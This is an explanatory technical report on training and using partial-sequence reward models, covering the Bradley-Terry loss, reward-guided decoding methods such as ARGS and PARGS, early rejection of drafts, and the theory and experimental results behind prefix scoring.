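# Training partial-sequence reward models from preference pairs

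## What a partial-sequence reward model is and what it is used for

A partial-sequence reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the beginning of a text before the rest is written. It is a variant of the reward model, a standard part of training chat assistants, which scores a text once it is complete. Software can use the early score to steer a language model word by word, to abandon a weak draft before generating the rest, or to work out which part of a response went wrong. These models are hard to train because people compare finished responses, and hardly anyone has recorded which of two beginnings is better.

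Language models generate text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special end-of-sequence token. The finished response is y. Its first i tokens, written y_1:i, are a prefix, or partial sequence, so a response of 200 tokens has 200 prefixes, including the full response. The model that generates the response is called the base model, and π_ref denotes its probabilities.

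### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe as training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, then adjusting the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. The preferences are usually pairs, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists among the simplest and most common kinds of feedback. A preference pair is a prompt with two full responses. An annotator has marked one response as preferred (the winner) and the other as rejected (the loser).

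The annotator gives no marks out of ten, only a choice, and the reward model has to turn many such choices into a number r(y) for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their scores:

P(winner preferred) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the loss

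−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

averaged over all pairs. Suppose the model currently gives the winner 2 and the loser 1. The gap is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Had the model given the winner 1 and the loser 2, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and the next training step would push the two scores apart harder. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.31 as scores of 2 and 1, so a reward has no meaning by itself, only in comparison with another response to the same prompt.

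A full-sequence reward model learns from comparisons of finished responses. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. In the common design, that layer produces a number at every token, so software can read a score for any prefix without extra work. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard loss uses only the output at the final token and discards the others. A model can therefore fit every comparison of finished responses and still give their beginnings arbitrary scores. A partial-sequence reward model is trained in a way that is meant to make those earlier scores meaningful.

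### Steering the next token

The most direct use is reward-guided decoding, in which the base model stays as it is and a reward model adjusts the choice of each token or segment. Its attraction is cost. Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of hardware, and someone has to repeat it for every new model, whereas a reward model can be much smaller and can guide more than one base model. In the version that Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, work with, each candidate for the next token gets the score

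log π_ref(token) + β · r(prefix plus token).

The first term measures how likely the token is under the base model, the second is the reward model's score for the text with that token added, and β sets their relative weight. The software appends each of the k most likely tokens (ten in the experiments) to the prefix, scores the resulting text, adds the two weighted terms, and converts the sums back into probabilities.

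In this example, the prompt is "How do I put out burning oil in a pan?" and the response so far is "Cover it with". The base model has three candidates for what comes next, and β is 1. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Base probability | log π_ref | r(prefix plus token) | Sum | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.50 | −0.69 | −1.0 | −1.69 | 0.14 |
| a | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.61 |
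| baking | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.5 | −1.11 | 0.25 |

To get the new probabilities, the decoder raises e to each sum and divides each result by their total. "Water", the base model's most likely token and a dangerous answer, drops from 50% to 14%, while "a", which may lead to "a metal lid", doubles to 61%. With β at 2, "a" would reach 78%. The base probabilities would not change if β were 0 or if the reward model gave all three prefixes the same score. The decoder then either samples a token from the new distribution or takes the most likely one, and repeats the procedure for the next position.

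The reward model scores only unfinished text in this loop, except when a candidate is the end-of-sequence token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the same formula for token-level guidance in general and states that methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score.

The loop also adds computation, because every candidate needs its own score. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023), an early method of this kind, avoids part of it by using a reward model that reads strictly left to right. Such a model can store its computations for the existing prefix and process only the new token. Without that, scoring k candidates at each of m positions means processing a number of tokens that grows with k times m squared. Rashid and colleagues estimate the extra computation at 4.3 times that of the base model when the base model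 is the small GPT2-large, but only 0.47 times when the same reward model guides the much larger Llama-2-7B. Sampling ten full responses and keeping the best adds 9 times the base model's computation in either case. A follow-up paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), replaces the separate calls with a model, FaRMA, that scores every possible next token at once. This cut the average generation time for summaries of Reddit posts from 19.4 seconds to 2.99.

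### Dropping weak drafts early

Best-of-N sampling generates N full responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It works well and needs only a full-sequence reward model, but it is wasteful because it discards every other response. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider et al., 2024) puts practical values of N between 4 and 128, while competing with the best fine-tuning methods may take 1,000 to 60,000 samples.

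The remedy is to score the drafts part-way. For a prompt asking how to break into someone's bank account, one draft opened with a refusal and another began to explain how hackers proceed. Part-way through, the refusal scored 2.92 and the other −1.88. When complete, they scored 8.19 and −0.50, so the early ranking held. In this example, stopping every draft whose part-way score fell below that of the eventual best would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. That figure is idealised, because the eventual best draft isn't known in advance. The working algorithm starts with far more drafts than the graphics processor (GPU) has memory to complete, and discards a fixed share of them, those with the lowest scores, whenever memory is about to run out. Best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to reach a reward comparable to what this method reached on one.

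These results came from ordinary full-sequence reward models, so they help show how much the mismatch matters in practice: such models can give informative scores to partial responses. Sun and colleagues claim no more than that. They note that these models normally learn from full responses, and that the first few tokens cannot determine the score because the text may continue unexpectedly.

The same idea works within a single step of a mathematical solution. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies process reward models, which score the steps of a solution and not only its final answer, before a step is complete. The paper's simplest explanation of why this should work treats the score as a sum of independent contributions from each token. The correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after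 all L is then √(τ/L), so a correlation of 0.8 requires 64% of the text. Measured correlations passed 0.78 after 32 tokens and 0.9 after 64. With base models of about 3 billion parameters, rejecting weak candidates at this stage cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without lowering accuracy. But the correlation compares a reward model's early score with the same model's later score, so it shows that the score settles early, not that the early score is right about the answer.

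Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026), in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*, measured the signal against correct answers and found that it appears much later. They sampled many long reasoning paths per problem from the model Qwen3-8B and chose the answer by a vote that gave confident paths more weight. Confidence scores from full paths raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points on average. Scores from the first 4,096 tokens, about 22% of a path, raised it by 0.91 points, or 53% of the full-path gain. The signal was close to zero over the first 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Their score is the model's confidence, computed from its token probabilities, so a trained reward model might extract more from the same opening, although a long solution may not reveal much at the start.

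Once a search has also discarded every prefix that could lead to the correct solution, more computation won't recover it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that pruning a prefix is safe only when failing a check guarantees that every completion of it fails, and learned scores generally don't guarantee this.

### Crediting parts of a response during training

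Reinforcement learning samples responses from the language model, scores them and updates the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. In RLHF, the reward typically arrives only after the last token, so it is hard to tell how much each token contributed to it. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes this credit assignment problem. *ARCA* (2026) covers several methods that address it by deriving token-level rewards from preference data, and others that spread the score for a full response over its tokens.

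*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains the drawback of using a single final reward with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that gives every token of a solution the same credit. If a solution sets up a problem correctly but makes a mistake in its last step, training penalises the good steps along with the bad one. A prefix score can avoid this by crediting each segment with the change in score from its start to its end. Suppose that four completions are sampled at each of three successive points, and that two, three and one of them reach the right answer. The estimated chance of success goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.25, so the first segment gets +0.25 and the second, which presumably contains the mistake, gets −0.5.

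In experiments with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, step rewards of this kind beat plain GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but the sampled completions used 91% of all generated tokens. When both methods were limited to the same number of tokens, the step-reward method completed 50 updates to plain GRPO's 584 and scored 14.3 points lower. A trained partial-sequence model would avoid most of that computation during reinforcement learning because it is trained beforehand. Reducing the computation may not be enough, however, since none of the four dense-reward variants in the study beat plain GRPO even with as much training time.

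### Why the labels are missing, and what can replace them

All of these uses require a score for the prefix y_1:i, but most preference datasets compare only complete responses, and annotators find incomplete texts hard to compare (Rashid et al., 2024). A prefix is hard to judge even for careful annotators, because its quality depends entirely on how it might continue. For example, in advice about a grease fire, "Cover it with a" is a good start if the next words are "metal lid" and a terrible one if they are "glass of water".

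One natural way to define a prefix's value is as the average reward of its possible completions. Hariri and colleagues show that when a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it, the best possible score for the prefix is the expected reward of that completion. Suppose the lid answer has a reward of 2 and the water answer has a reward of −3. If the base model continues with the lid 90% of the time, the prefix is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5. If another base model picks the lid only half the time, the same prefix is worth −0.5. The value depends on both the prefix and the model that continues it, so a score that is right for one model can be wrong for another. *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) describes this problem in process reward models, where a prefix can get a high score because the stronger model that supplied completions during training could finish it correctly,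 although the model in use probably could not.

Direct comparisons of prefixes are scarce, so developers derive the training signal in other ways. Label inheritance treats every prefix of the winning response as preferred to the equally long prefix of the losing one. Edits provide pairs in which a corrected response wins over the original, along with a record of where each change was made. Rollouts are completions sampled from a prefix, which a full-sequence reward model scores to give a training target for that prefix. Step labels are judgements on the individual steps of a solution, and a process reward model can learn from them directly. Structural constraints build a relation between prefix scores and the full-response score into the model. *TARo* (2026) describes one such method, GenARM, in which the reward for a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under a second language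 model, and the running total at any token serves as a score for the prefix ending there.

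## Why a model trained on full responses can misjudge their beginnings

The simplest way to get prefix scores is to use an existing reward model. Full-sequence models are easy to download, and they output scores for both unfinished and finished text. ARGS, a decoding method that Khanov and colleagues published in 2024, runs the decoding loop from the burning-oil example with scores from a full-sequence reward model, so it doesn't require training a new one. Rashid and colleagues argue that the prefix scores in this procedure may be meaningless, and support this with a short theorem.

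### What the loss leaves open

Theorem 1 of the paper states that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may assign any real number as the score r(y_1:i) of any prefix y_1:i shorter than the full response.

The proof splits each score into contributions from single tokens, so that the score of a prefix is a running total:

r(y_1:i) = r(y_1) + r(y_2 | y_1) + … + r(y_i | y_1:i−1).

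Training constrains only the total for the finished response, and only relative to the totals of other responses to the same prompt. A 200-token response therefore has one constrained total and 200 unknown contributions. Infinitely many sets of contributions add up to the same total, and each set implies different prefix scores. There are also more unknowns than equations across all prompts, responses and positions.

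The table uses invented numbers to show three possible reward models for the response "Use a lid". The finished response is the same words followed by the end-of-sequence token.

| Reward model | "Use" | "Use a" | "Use a lid" | Finished response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| C | −3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

All three models have the same loss on every comparison involving this response, because the loss uses only the last column. A developer would want a model like A, whereas C would guide the decoder at random.

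B is the extreme case that Rashid and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. During decoding, it gives every candidate token except the end-of-sequence token a reward of zero, so the guidance affects only when the answer ends. With β at 1, a reward of 2 multiplies the odds of stopping by e², or about 7.4. The size of this effect is arbitrary, because adding 10 to the score of every finished response would make the decoder far more likely to stop without changing any of the comparisons.

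### From the loss to a trained network

The theorem describes what the loss permits if training can set every prefix score independently. But a neural network computes all its scores with the same weights, so if it has learned to give low scores to finished responses that contain dangerous advice, it will probably do the same for unfinished ones. Finished responses also vary in length, and the first half of a long answer can look much like a complete short one. This may be enough to make prefix scores useful, but the theorem can't show whether it is, so trained models have to be tested.

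Rashid and colleagues compared a full-sequence reward model's preferences with those of two human raters. They divided 40 Reddit posts, each with two human-written summaries, into four groups. In three groups they cut the summaries at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, and in the fourth they left them complete. The raters picked the summary in each pair that looked more promising to complete, or marked a tie. Excluding ties, the model agreed with the raters on 50%, 43% and 50% of the truncated pairs, and on 80% of the complete ones.

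The pattern fits the theorem, but each percentage is based on about ten pairs, and fewer after ties are excluded. At the 95% confidence level, five agreements out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, and eight out of ten with 44% to 97%. If the raters were guessing about the truncated summaries, even a perfect prefix score would agree with them only half the time, however large the sample. Rashid and colleagues don't report how often the two raters agreed with each other.

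*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports a much larger test. Seven standard reward models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, were trained on 90% of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested on the rest. They picked the preferred response in 83.9% to 93.5% of cases when given complete responses, but in only 48.0% to 60.1% when given the first half of each. Guessing would give 50%, and only the two largest models reached 60%. In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained and tested on every combination of three datasets, and its accuracy at the halfway point stayed between 48.9% and 53.8%.

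In this dataset, the first half of a response contains evidence of which response is better, but training with the standard loss did not teach the network to use it. When the loss also included two terms that tie the score at each token to later scores, the same kind of network reached up to 88.9% accuracy at the halfway point, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 51.1% to 84.7%. This is the closest thing to a confirmation of the theorem in trained networks. How much can be judged from the first half depends on the data. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, a common set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the improved model reached only 66.1% halfway, compared with 72.5% on complete responses.

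Reward models trained on full responses seem to do little better on shorter prefixes. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that these models scored the preferred response's prefix higher in 57% of HH-RLHF pairs when the prefixes were 5 tokens long, and in 60% when they were 50 tokens long.

The scores also fluctuate from token to token. For the standard Llama 3.1 8B reward model, the mean squared change between consecutive tokens was 9.18, or a typical change of about 3 points. Scores for partial responses typically differed from the final score by about 3.7 points, so one more token could move the score almost as far as the whole rest of the response. This is a particular problem for ARGS, because if noise makes the scores of two candidate next tokens differ by 3 points, the odds between them change by a factor of 20 when β is 1.

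### Correlations between early and final scores

Other studies of full-sequence models have found much more favourable results. Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to a single prompt, scored each after 256 tokens and again when complete, and found a substantial correlation between the two scores. They repeated this for 100 prompts and again described the scores as positively correlated, but they expect the strength of the correlation to vary between prompts.

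*InCo-DPO* (2025) sampled five responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. The score of the first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the score of the full response. This figure probably overstates how well early scores can guide decoding. Responses shorter than 100 tokens are their own prefixes, so their two scores are identical. The calculation also appears to pool all the prompts, and some prompts get high scores whatever the response. These differences between prompts raise the correlation but don't help a decoder choose between two drafts for the same prompt.

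*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) also reports a positive correlation between partial and complete rewards, for responses generated in blocks of fixed size. For process reward models, Cheshmi and colleagues found that the relation strengthens as the prefix grows. Halfway through a single reasoning step, the correlation between the partial score and the full-step score was 0.79 for one model and 0.85 for another (straight-line fits explained 63% and 72% of the variance). Cheshmi and colleagues' simple model, which treats token contributions as independent, predicts 0.71 at that point. However, process reward models learn from step-level judgements, so these results are weak evidence about a model trained only on finished responses.

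A correlation of 0.8 between early and final scores is hard to reconcile with near-random accuracy at the halfway point. If the differences between two responses' early scores and between their final scores are jointly normal with that correlation, the early and final scores rank the pair the same way about 80% of the time. A model that ranks 92% of complete pairs correctly should then rank roughly 75% of half-finished pairs correctly, provided its errors are independent. The standard Llama model ranked only 51% correctly. Pooling, short responses, and differences between reward models and datasets could each explain part of the gap.

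The end-of-sequence token may also matter. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* notes that the score often jumps at this token, even in models trained to give coherent scores throughout a response. A score read in the middle of a response is computed without the token. Software that submits a truncated draft as a complete message may add it, which makes the input more like the reward model's training data. A developer can test this conjecture with little compute by scoring the same prefixes with and without the token.

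### What happens when software acts on the scores

These correlations compare a model only with itself, so a better test is to guide generation with the partial scores and have a different model judge the results.

Quamar and colleagues sampled several candidates for each block and kept the one with the highest partial score. They call their scorers process reward models, but the one for HH-RLHF was trained on ordinary human preference data. In one version of the search, they used most of the samples on the early blocks. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this version beat unguided responses more often than best-of-30 sampling did with the same amount of compute, for all eight base models. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, its win rate was 78.0%, compared with 68.7% for best-of-30. Shifting the samples to the late blocks gave worse results. Choosing among many first blocks would have wasted samples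 if their scores had been arbitrary, so these scores must have carried some information.

Sun and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to judge their early-rejection method, set to discard half of the remaining drafts in each round. Averaged over three base models, its responses beat those of best-of-120 sampling in 66% of comparisons, compared with 63% for best-of-3,840, which uses far more computation. With Mistral-7B, however, the early-rejection method won only 69%, while best-of-3,840 won 76%.

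The evidence for ARGS is weaker. Rashid and colleagues had a separate full-sequence reward model score the output. On Reddit summaries, ARGS averaged 1.57 and the unguided base model −0.11, so decoding was clearly not unguided, as it would be in the extreme case. But the base model sampled its tokens while ARGS always took the top candidate, which could account for some of the gain. In English-to-German translation, where the baseline also took the top token, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4. Each score has an uncertainty of more than 3 points, so the drop doesn't prove harm, but there is no sign of benefit either.

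The most direct comparison keeps greedy token selection and changes only the reward model. Using a reward model also trained on prefixes raised the average reward from 1.57 to 2.06 on summaries and from 0.01 to 0.21 on UltraFeedback, but left it at −0.97 on HH-RLHF dialogue. The standard errors are about 0.2 on summaries and 0.12 on UltraFeedback, so the gains are modest and uncertain. When the new method sampled tokens instead, its advantage over ARGS on summaries was statistically clear. Full-sequence scores seem to be a poor but not useless guide for choosing individual tokens.

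### Which uses the scores can support

The results make more sense given how precise the score must be for each use. Discarding half of a large set of drafts is safe as long as the score ranks the eventual best draft in the upper half. Drafts are also easier to rank because they differ a lot after 100 or 200 tokens, when one may have refused the request and another may have answered it. Token-level guidance requires the score to correctly order prefixes that differ only in their last token, at every position. An error of one or two points may therefore be harmless when discarding drafts but determine which token is chosen during token-level guidance.

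For ordinary chat responses, a full-sequence model can reasonably be used to drop weak drafts after about 100 to 250 tokens, if the software keeps a generous share of the drafts. Below about 50 tokens, its preferences are only slightly better than chance on the available figures. The model is less suited to choosing among several sampled blocks than to dropping drafts, though the results of Quamar and colleagues suggest that this can work. It is a bad choice for picking individual tokens or for deciding which of two particular half-finished responses is better. These token counts are rough because the studies use different reward models and because responses vary in length, so a 100-token prefix may be most of an answer or only a small part of it.

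Cheshmi and colleagues offer a formula for the risk of pruning. With N candidates, the probability of discarding the one that would have scored highest is at most

(N − 1) · exp(−Δ² / 4σ²),

where Δ is the smallest expected gap in partial score between that candidate and any other, and σ measures the noise. With 16 candidates and a gap of five times the noise, the bound is 3%. At four times the noise it is 27%, and at twice the noise it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The derivation also assumes that expected partial scores rank the candidates in the same order as expected final scores. Training on full responses does nothing to ensure this, by Theorem 1, so a developer has to check it for each reward model. Cheshmi and colleagues recommend measuring the gap on held-out data before relying on a cut-off. A simpler check is to complete all the drafts for a few hundred prompts, score them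 at the intended cut-off, and count how often the eventual winner would have survived.

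## Turning one full-response comparison into many prefix comparisons

By Theorem 1, the standard loss leaves prefix scores free, so one remedy is to apply the loss to prefixes as well. Rashid and colleagues do this in PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling), which needs no new annotations because each prefix inherits the preference label of its full response.

### The procedure on one pair

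For a prompt x with a winner y^w and a loser y^l, training goes as follows.

1. Choose a length i and keep the first i tokens of each response.
2. If one response has fewer than i tokens, fill the gap with padding, a dummy token without content.
3. Mark the winner's prefix as preferred. This step is label inheritance.
4. Compute the loss −log σ(r(y^w_1:i) − r(y^l_1:i)) and adjust the reward model to lower it.
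5. Repeat with other lengths.

Suppose annotators comparing two responses about the burning oil preferred "Turn off the heat and cover it" to "Turn on the tap". In the table, each word is one token, each response ends with an end-of-sequence token, and the scores at the three cuts are invented.

| Cut | Winner's prefix | Loser's prefix | Scores | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
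| 1 | Turn | Turn | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Turn off | Turn on | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 6 | Turn off the heat and cover | Turn on the tap (end, padding) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

At the first cut the two prefixes are identical, so any change to the weights moves both scores equally and the loss stays at 0.69. The second cut trains the model to score "Turn off" above "Turn on". These prefixes differ only in their last word, which is the kind of distinction token-level decoding needs. At the sixth cut the losing response has ended, so the model compares an unfinished response with a finished one. From the eighth token on, both responses are complete and the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

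Rashid and colleagues take the inherited label to mean only that one prefix comes from a response that won and the other from a response that lost. For their summary and dialogue experiments, they started from a published reward model built on the language model DeBERTa-v3-large and trained it on prefixes for one additional pass through the data.

Xie and colleagues build their training pairs the same way, including the padding. They describe cutting either at every token position or at positions drawn at random between 1 and the length of the longer response. Random sampling keeps the dataset from growing with response length.

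### What the scores converge to

Label inheritance contradicts itself if taken literally. Xie and colleagues call the ideal "score consistency", meaning that if one full response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They argue that a reward model with this property would guide a token-by-token search to the response it scores highest.

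Now suppose "Cover it with a" begins both the best response in a dataset, which recommends a metal lid, and the worst, which recommends a glass of water. "Turn off the heat" begins a response of middling quality. The lid response beats the middling one, so "Cover it with a" must score at least as high as "Turn off the heat". But the middling response beats the water response, so "Turn off the heat" must also score at least as high as "Cover it with a". Only equal scores satisfy both requirements, and then the search has no basis for choosing between the two beginnings.

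Any large dataset will contain such conflicts, and training settles on a compromise. Lemma 2 of the PARGS paper states what the compromise is. With unlimited preference data and a "sufficiently expressive" reward model, the trained scores satisfy

σ(r(y1_1:i) − r(y2_1:j)) = P_data(y1 beats y2 | x, y1_1:i, y2_1:j).

The right-hand side is how often a response that begins with the first prefix beats one that begins with the second. If the first response wins 70 out of 100 such comparisons, the model should predict a preference of 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

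If the first response wins a share p of these comparisons and the model predicts q, the average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p. Rashid and colleagues express this step of the proof with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions, and argue that an expressive enough model reduces it to zero.

The lemma makes label inheritance easier to defend. It allows individual labels to be wrong about which beginning is better, because the labels average out to a probability over many comparisons. It does not establish how often the labels are wrong, or in which tasks.

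### The score depends on who finished the prefix

That probability, like an average over completions, depends on how each prefix continues. Here the continuations come from the preference data. Suppose responses recommending a lid win 95% of their comparisons with responses that begin "Turn off the heat", and responses recommending water win 5%. If 90% of the responses that begin "Cover it with a" recommend the lid and the rest recommend water, the prefix wins 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, of the time, and the score gap is 1.8 in its favour. If only half recommend the lid, the prefix wins 50% of the time and the gap is zero.

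In their later paper on FaRMA, Rashid and colleagues also note that the value learned for a prefix depends on how often it led to a winning or a losing response in the data. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* similarly warns that its prefix scores estimate the outcome after a continuation typical of the training data, not "intrinsic prefix quality".

This matters because other writers produced the data, but the guided base model completes the prefix during decoding. A prefix that careless writers often continued badly will score low, even if the guided model would avoid their mistake.

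Some evidence suggests the problem is manageable. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, changing the dataset affected accuracy on half-finished responses no more than on complete ones. The paper also used such a model, without further training, to predict final rewards during reinforcement learning, and the quality of the results held up even as the language model's responses changed. But that model learned with a different loss, and neither test kept the prefixes fixed while changing only the model that completes them.

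The condition of unlimited data is also far from met in practice. A preference dataset will usually compare two particular 20-token prefixes only once, so the observed win rate is either 0 or 1. A network that memorised its training pairs would keep pushing the scores of such prefixes further apart. A network can approach the probabilities in the lemma only by generalising from similar prefixes, including those for other prompts.

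### Why one score per prefix is not enough

A large network can meet the "sufficiently expressive" condition in the sense that it can give any prefix any score, but it still gives each prefix only one score. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry model as giving each item a single latent strength, equal to e^r when r is the score. The odds between two items are the ratio of their strengths, so the odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. Ten prefixes have 45 pairwise probabilities but only 9 independent score differences, so scores can't reproduce most sets of probabilities.

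A small counterexample, calculated for this report and not taken from Rashid and colleagues, shows the consequence. Three prefixes of equal length each have three equally likely continuations, and the finished response with the higher value always wins the comparison.

| Prefix | Values of the finished responses |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

There are nine equally likely pairings of an A response with a B response. A wins five of them, because 2 and 4 each beat 1, and 9 beats all three. B also wins five of nine against C, and C wins five of nine against A. The preferences form a cycle, each with a probability of 5/9, or 55.6%.

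Lemma 2 would require r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) to each equal log(5/4), or about 0.22. But these differences always add up to zero, while 3 log(5/4) is about 0.67, so no reward model of any size can satisfy all three equations. If the data compares the three pairs equally often, the lowest loss comes from giving all three prefixes the same score and predicting 50% each time. The KL divergence in the proof therefore cannot fall below about 0.006 per comparison.

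The cycle persists even if annotators sometimes make mistakes. If they choose between finished responses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with the values in the table as scores, A beats B 50.3% of the time, B beats C 53.0% of the time, and C beats A 53.0% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can therefore fail for prefixes even when it holds exactly for finished responses.

An error of five or six percentage points would hardly affect a decoder, but larger errors can occur even without a cycle. Suppose every continuation of A is worth 5 and every continuation of C is worth 4, while B leads to 3 or 7 with equal probability. B then wins half its comparisons with either of the others, and A always beats C. If all pairs are equally common, the best single scores predict that A beats B 68% of the time, B beats C 68% of the time and A beats C 82% of the time. These scores correctly rank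 A above C, but at β = 1 they also double the odds of choosing A over B, although the two are equally likely to win.

The lemma holds only approximately. PARGS training finds the scores whose Bradley-Terry predictions best match the win rates in the data, and the match is closest for the pairs of prefixes that appear most often.

Even when the fit is exact, the score measures how often a prefix leads to a win, which can differ from the average quality of its continuations. A prefix whose continuations are always worth 4 wins two thirds of its comparisons with one whose continuations are equally likely to be worth 3, 3 or 12. PARGS therefore gives the first prefix the higher score, even though the second has the higher average, 6 against 4.

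### Prefixes of different lengths

Lemma 2 covers prefixes of any two lengths i and j, whereas the training loss cuts both responses at the same i. If all responses to a prompt had the same length, a model could add 5 to the score of every three-token prefix without changing any training comparison. Every three-token prefix might then score higher than every four-token prefix, and the loss would not correct this. Padding partly links scores across lengths because it lets the loss compare a short finished response with longer prefixes, but the loss never directly compares two unfinished texts of different lengths.

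Token-level decoding avoids this problem because all candidates for the next token produce prefixes of the same length. The problem does affect credit assignment, because a segment's credit is the difference between scores at two lengths and would include any arbitrary offset between them. It also affects searches that rank drafts of different lengths. For these uses, a developer would have to add a loss term that connects scores at successive positions, or at least check how the average score drifts with length.

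### What PARGS decoding computes

The aim of reward-guided decoding is to get the responses of a model fine-tuned with RLHF without doing the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning searches for a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for responses, that earns a high expected reward without moving too far from the base model. The best policy has a known formula:

π_RLHF(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Theorem 3 of the PARGS paper compares this policy with the one PARGS follows during decoding.

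The formula works for prefixes too. If r scores prefixes of length i, it gives a policy π_i over all prefixes of that length, and there is another policy π_(i−1) for prefixes one token shorter. Theorem 3 states that PARGS chooses the next token with a probability proportional to

π_i(y_1:i) / π_(i−1)(y_1:i−1).

Substituting the formula into both parts of the fraction shows why. The base probabilities reduce to π_ref(y_i | y_1:i−1), the probability of the next token. The rewards become exp(β r(y_1:i)) divided by exp(β r(y_1:i−1)). The divisor is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the decoder converts the results to probabilities. This leaves the decoding rule from the burning-oil example.

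In a single language model, the probability of the next token is also the probability of a prefix divided by that of the same prefix without its last token, but both probabilities come from the same policy. Here they come from policies for different lengths, which generally assign different probabilities to the earlier tokens. PARGS therefore does not, in general, reproduce the policy that RLHF would derive from full-response scores.

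Computing that policy exactly is infeasible. To find the probability of the next token, the decoder would have to sum π_RLHF(y) over every way to complete the response after that token, then divide by the same sum over every completion of the current prefix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten tokens left to write, a sum has about 10^47 terms. Other researchers approximate the sums by sampling. Rashid and colleagues instead accept the mismatch, so PARGS computes only one reward score for each of the k candidates at each step.

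A made-up example shows how large the mismatch can be. The base model is equally likely to begin its answer with "Cover" or "Turn". "Cover" leads half the time to the lid, with a reward of 2, and half the time to the water, with a reward of −3. "Turn" always leads to an answer with a reward of 0. Suppose that β is 1, that responses in the preference data continue each beginning with the same probabilities as the base model, and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model.

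The exact policy begins with "Cover" 79% of the time, because that beginning has a weight of 3.72, the average of e² and e⁻³, while "Turn" has a weight of 1. PARGS begins with "Cover" only 46% of the time, because responses that start this way won 46% of their comparisons. When choosing between the lid and the water, both policies pick the lid 99% of the time. The exact policy accounts for this later guidance from the first word. PARGS scores the first word as though the rest of the response would be sampled without guidance, so in this case it gives too little probability to a beginning that can lead to either the lid or the water.

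Rashid and colleagues argue that none of the policies for different prefix lengths is necessarily better than the others. This is hard to accept for most applications, because users read finished responses and annotators judged finished responses. The case for PARGS is instead that it takes little compute and its scores have at least some relation to quality, so experiments have to show whether it works.

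### Results on summaries

The summary experiments used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. The base model was GPT2-large, already trained to summarise such posts. The dialogue experiments used prompts from HH-RLHF and Llama-2-7B as the base model, with a reward model about 20 times smaller. Each figure is the average reward over 100 responses, with its standard error, as measured by a separate full-sequence reward model.

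| Method | Fine-tunes the base model? | TL;DR summaries | HH dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, sampling | no | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 |
| ARGS | no | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 |
| PARGS, most likely token | no | 2.06 ± 0.20 | −0.97 ± 0.18 |
| PARGS, sampling | no | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 |
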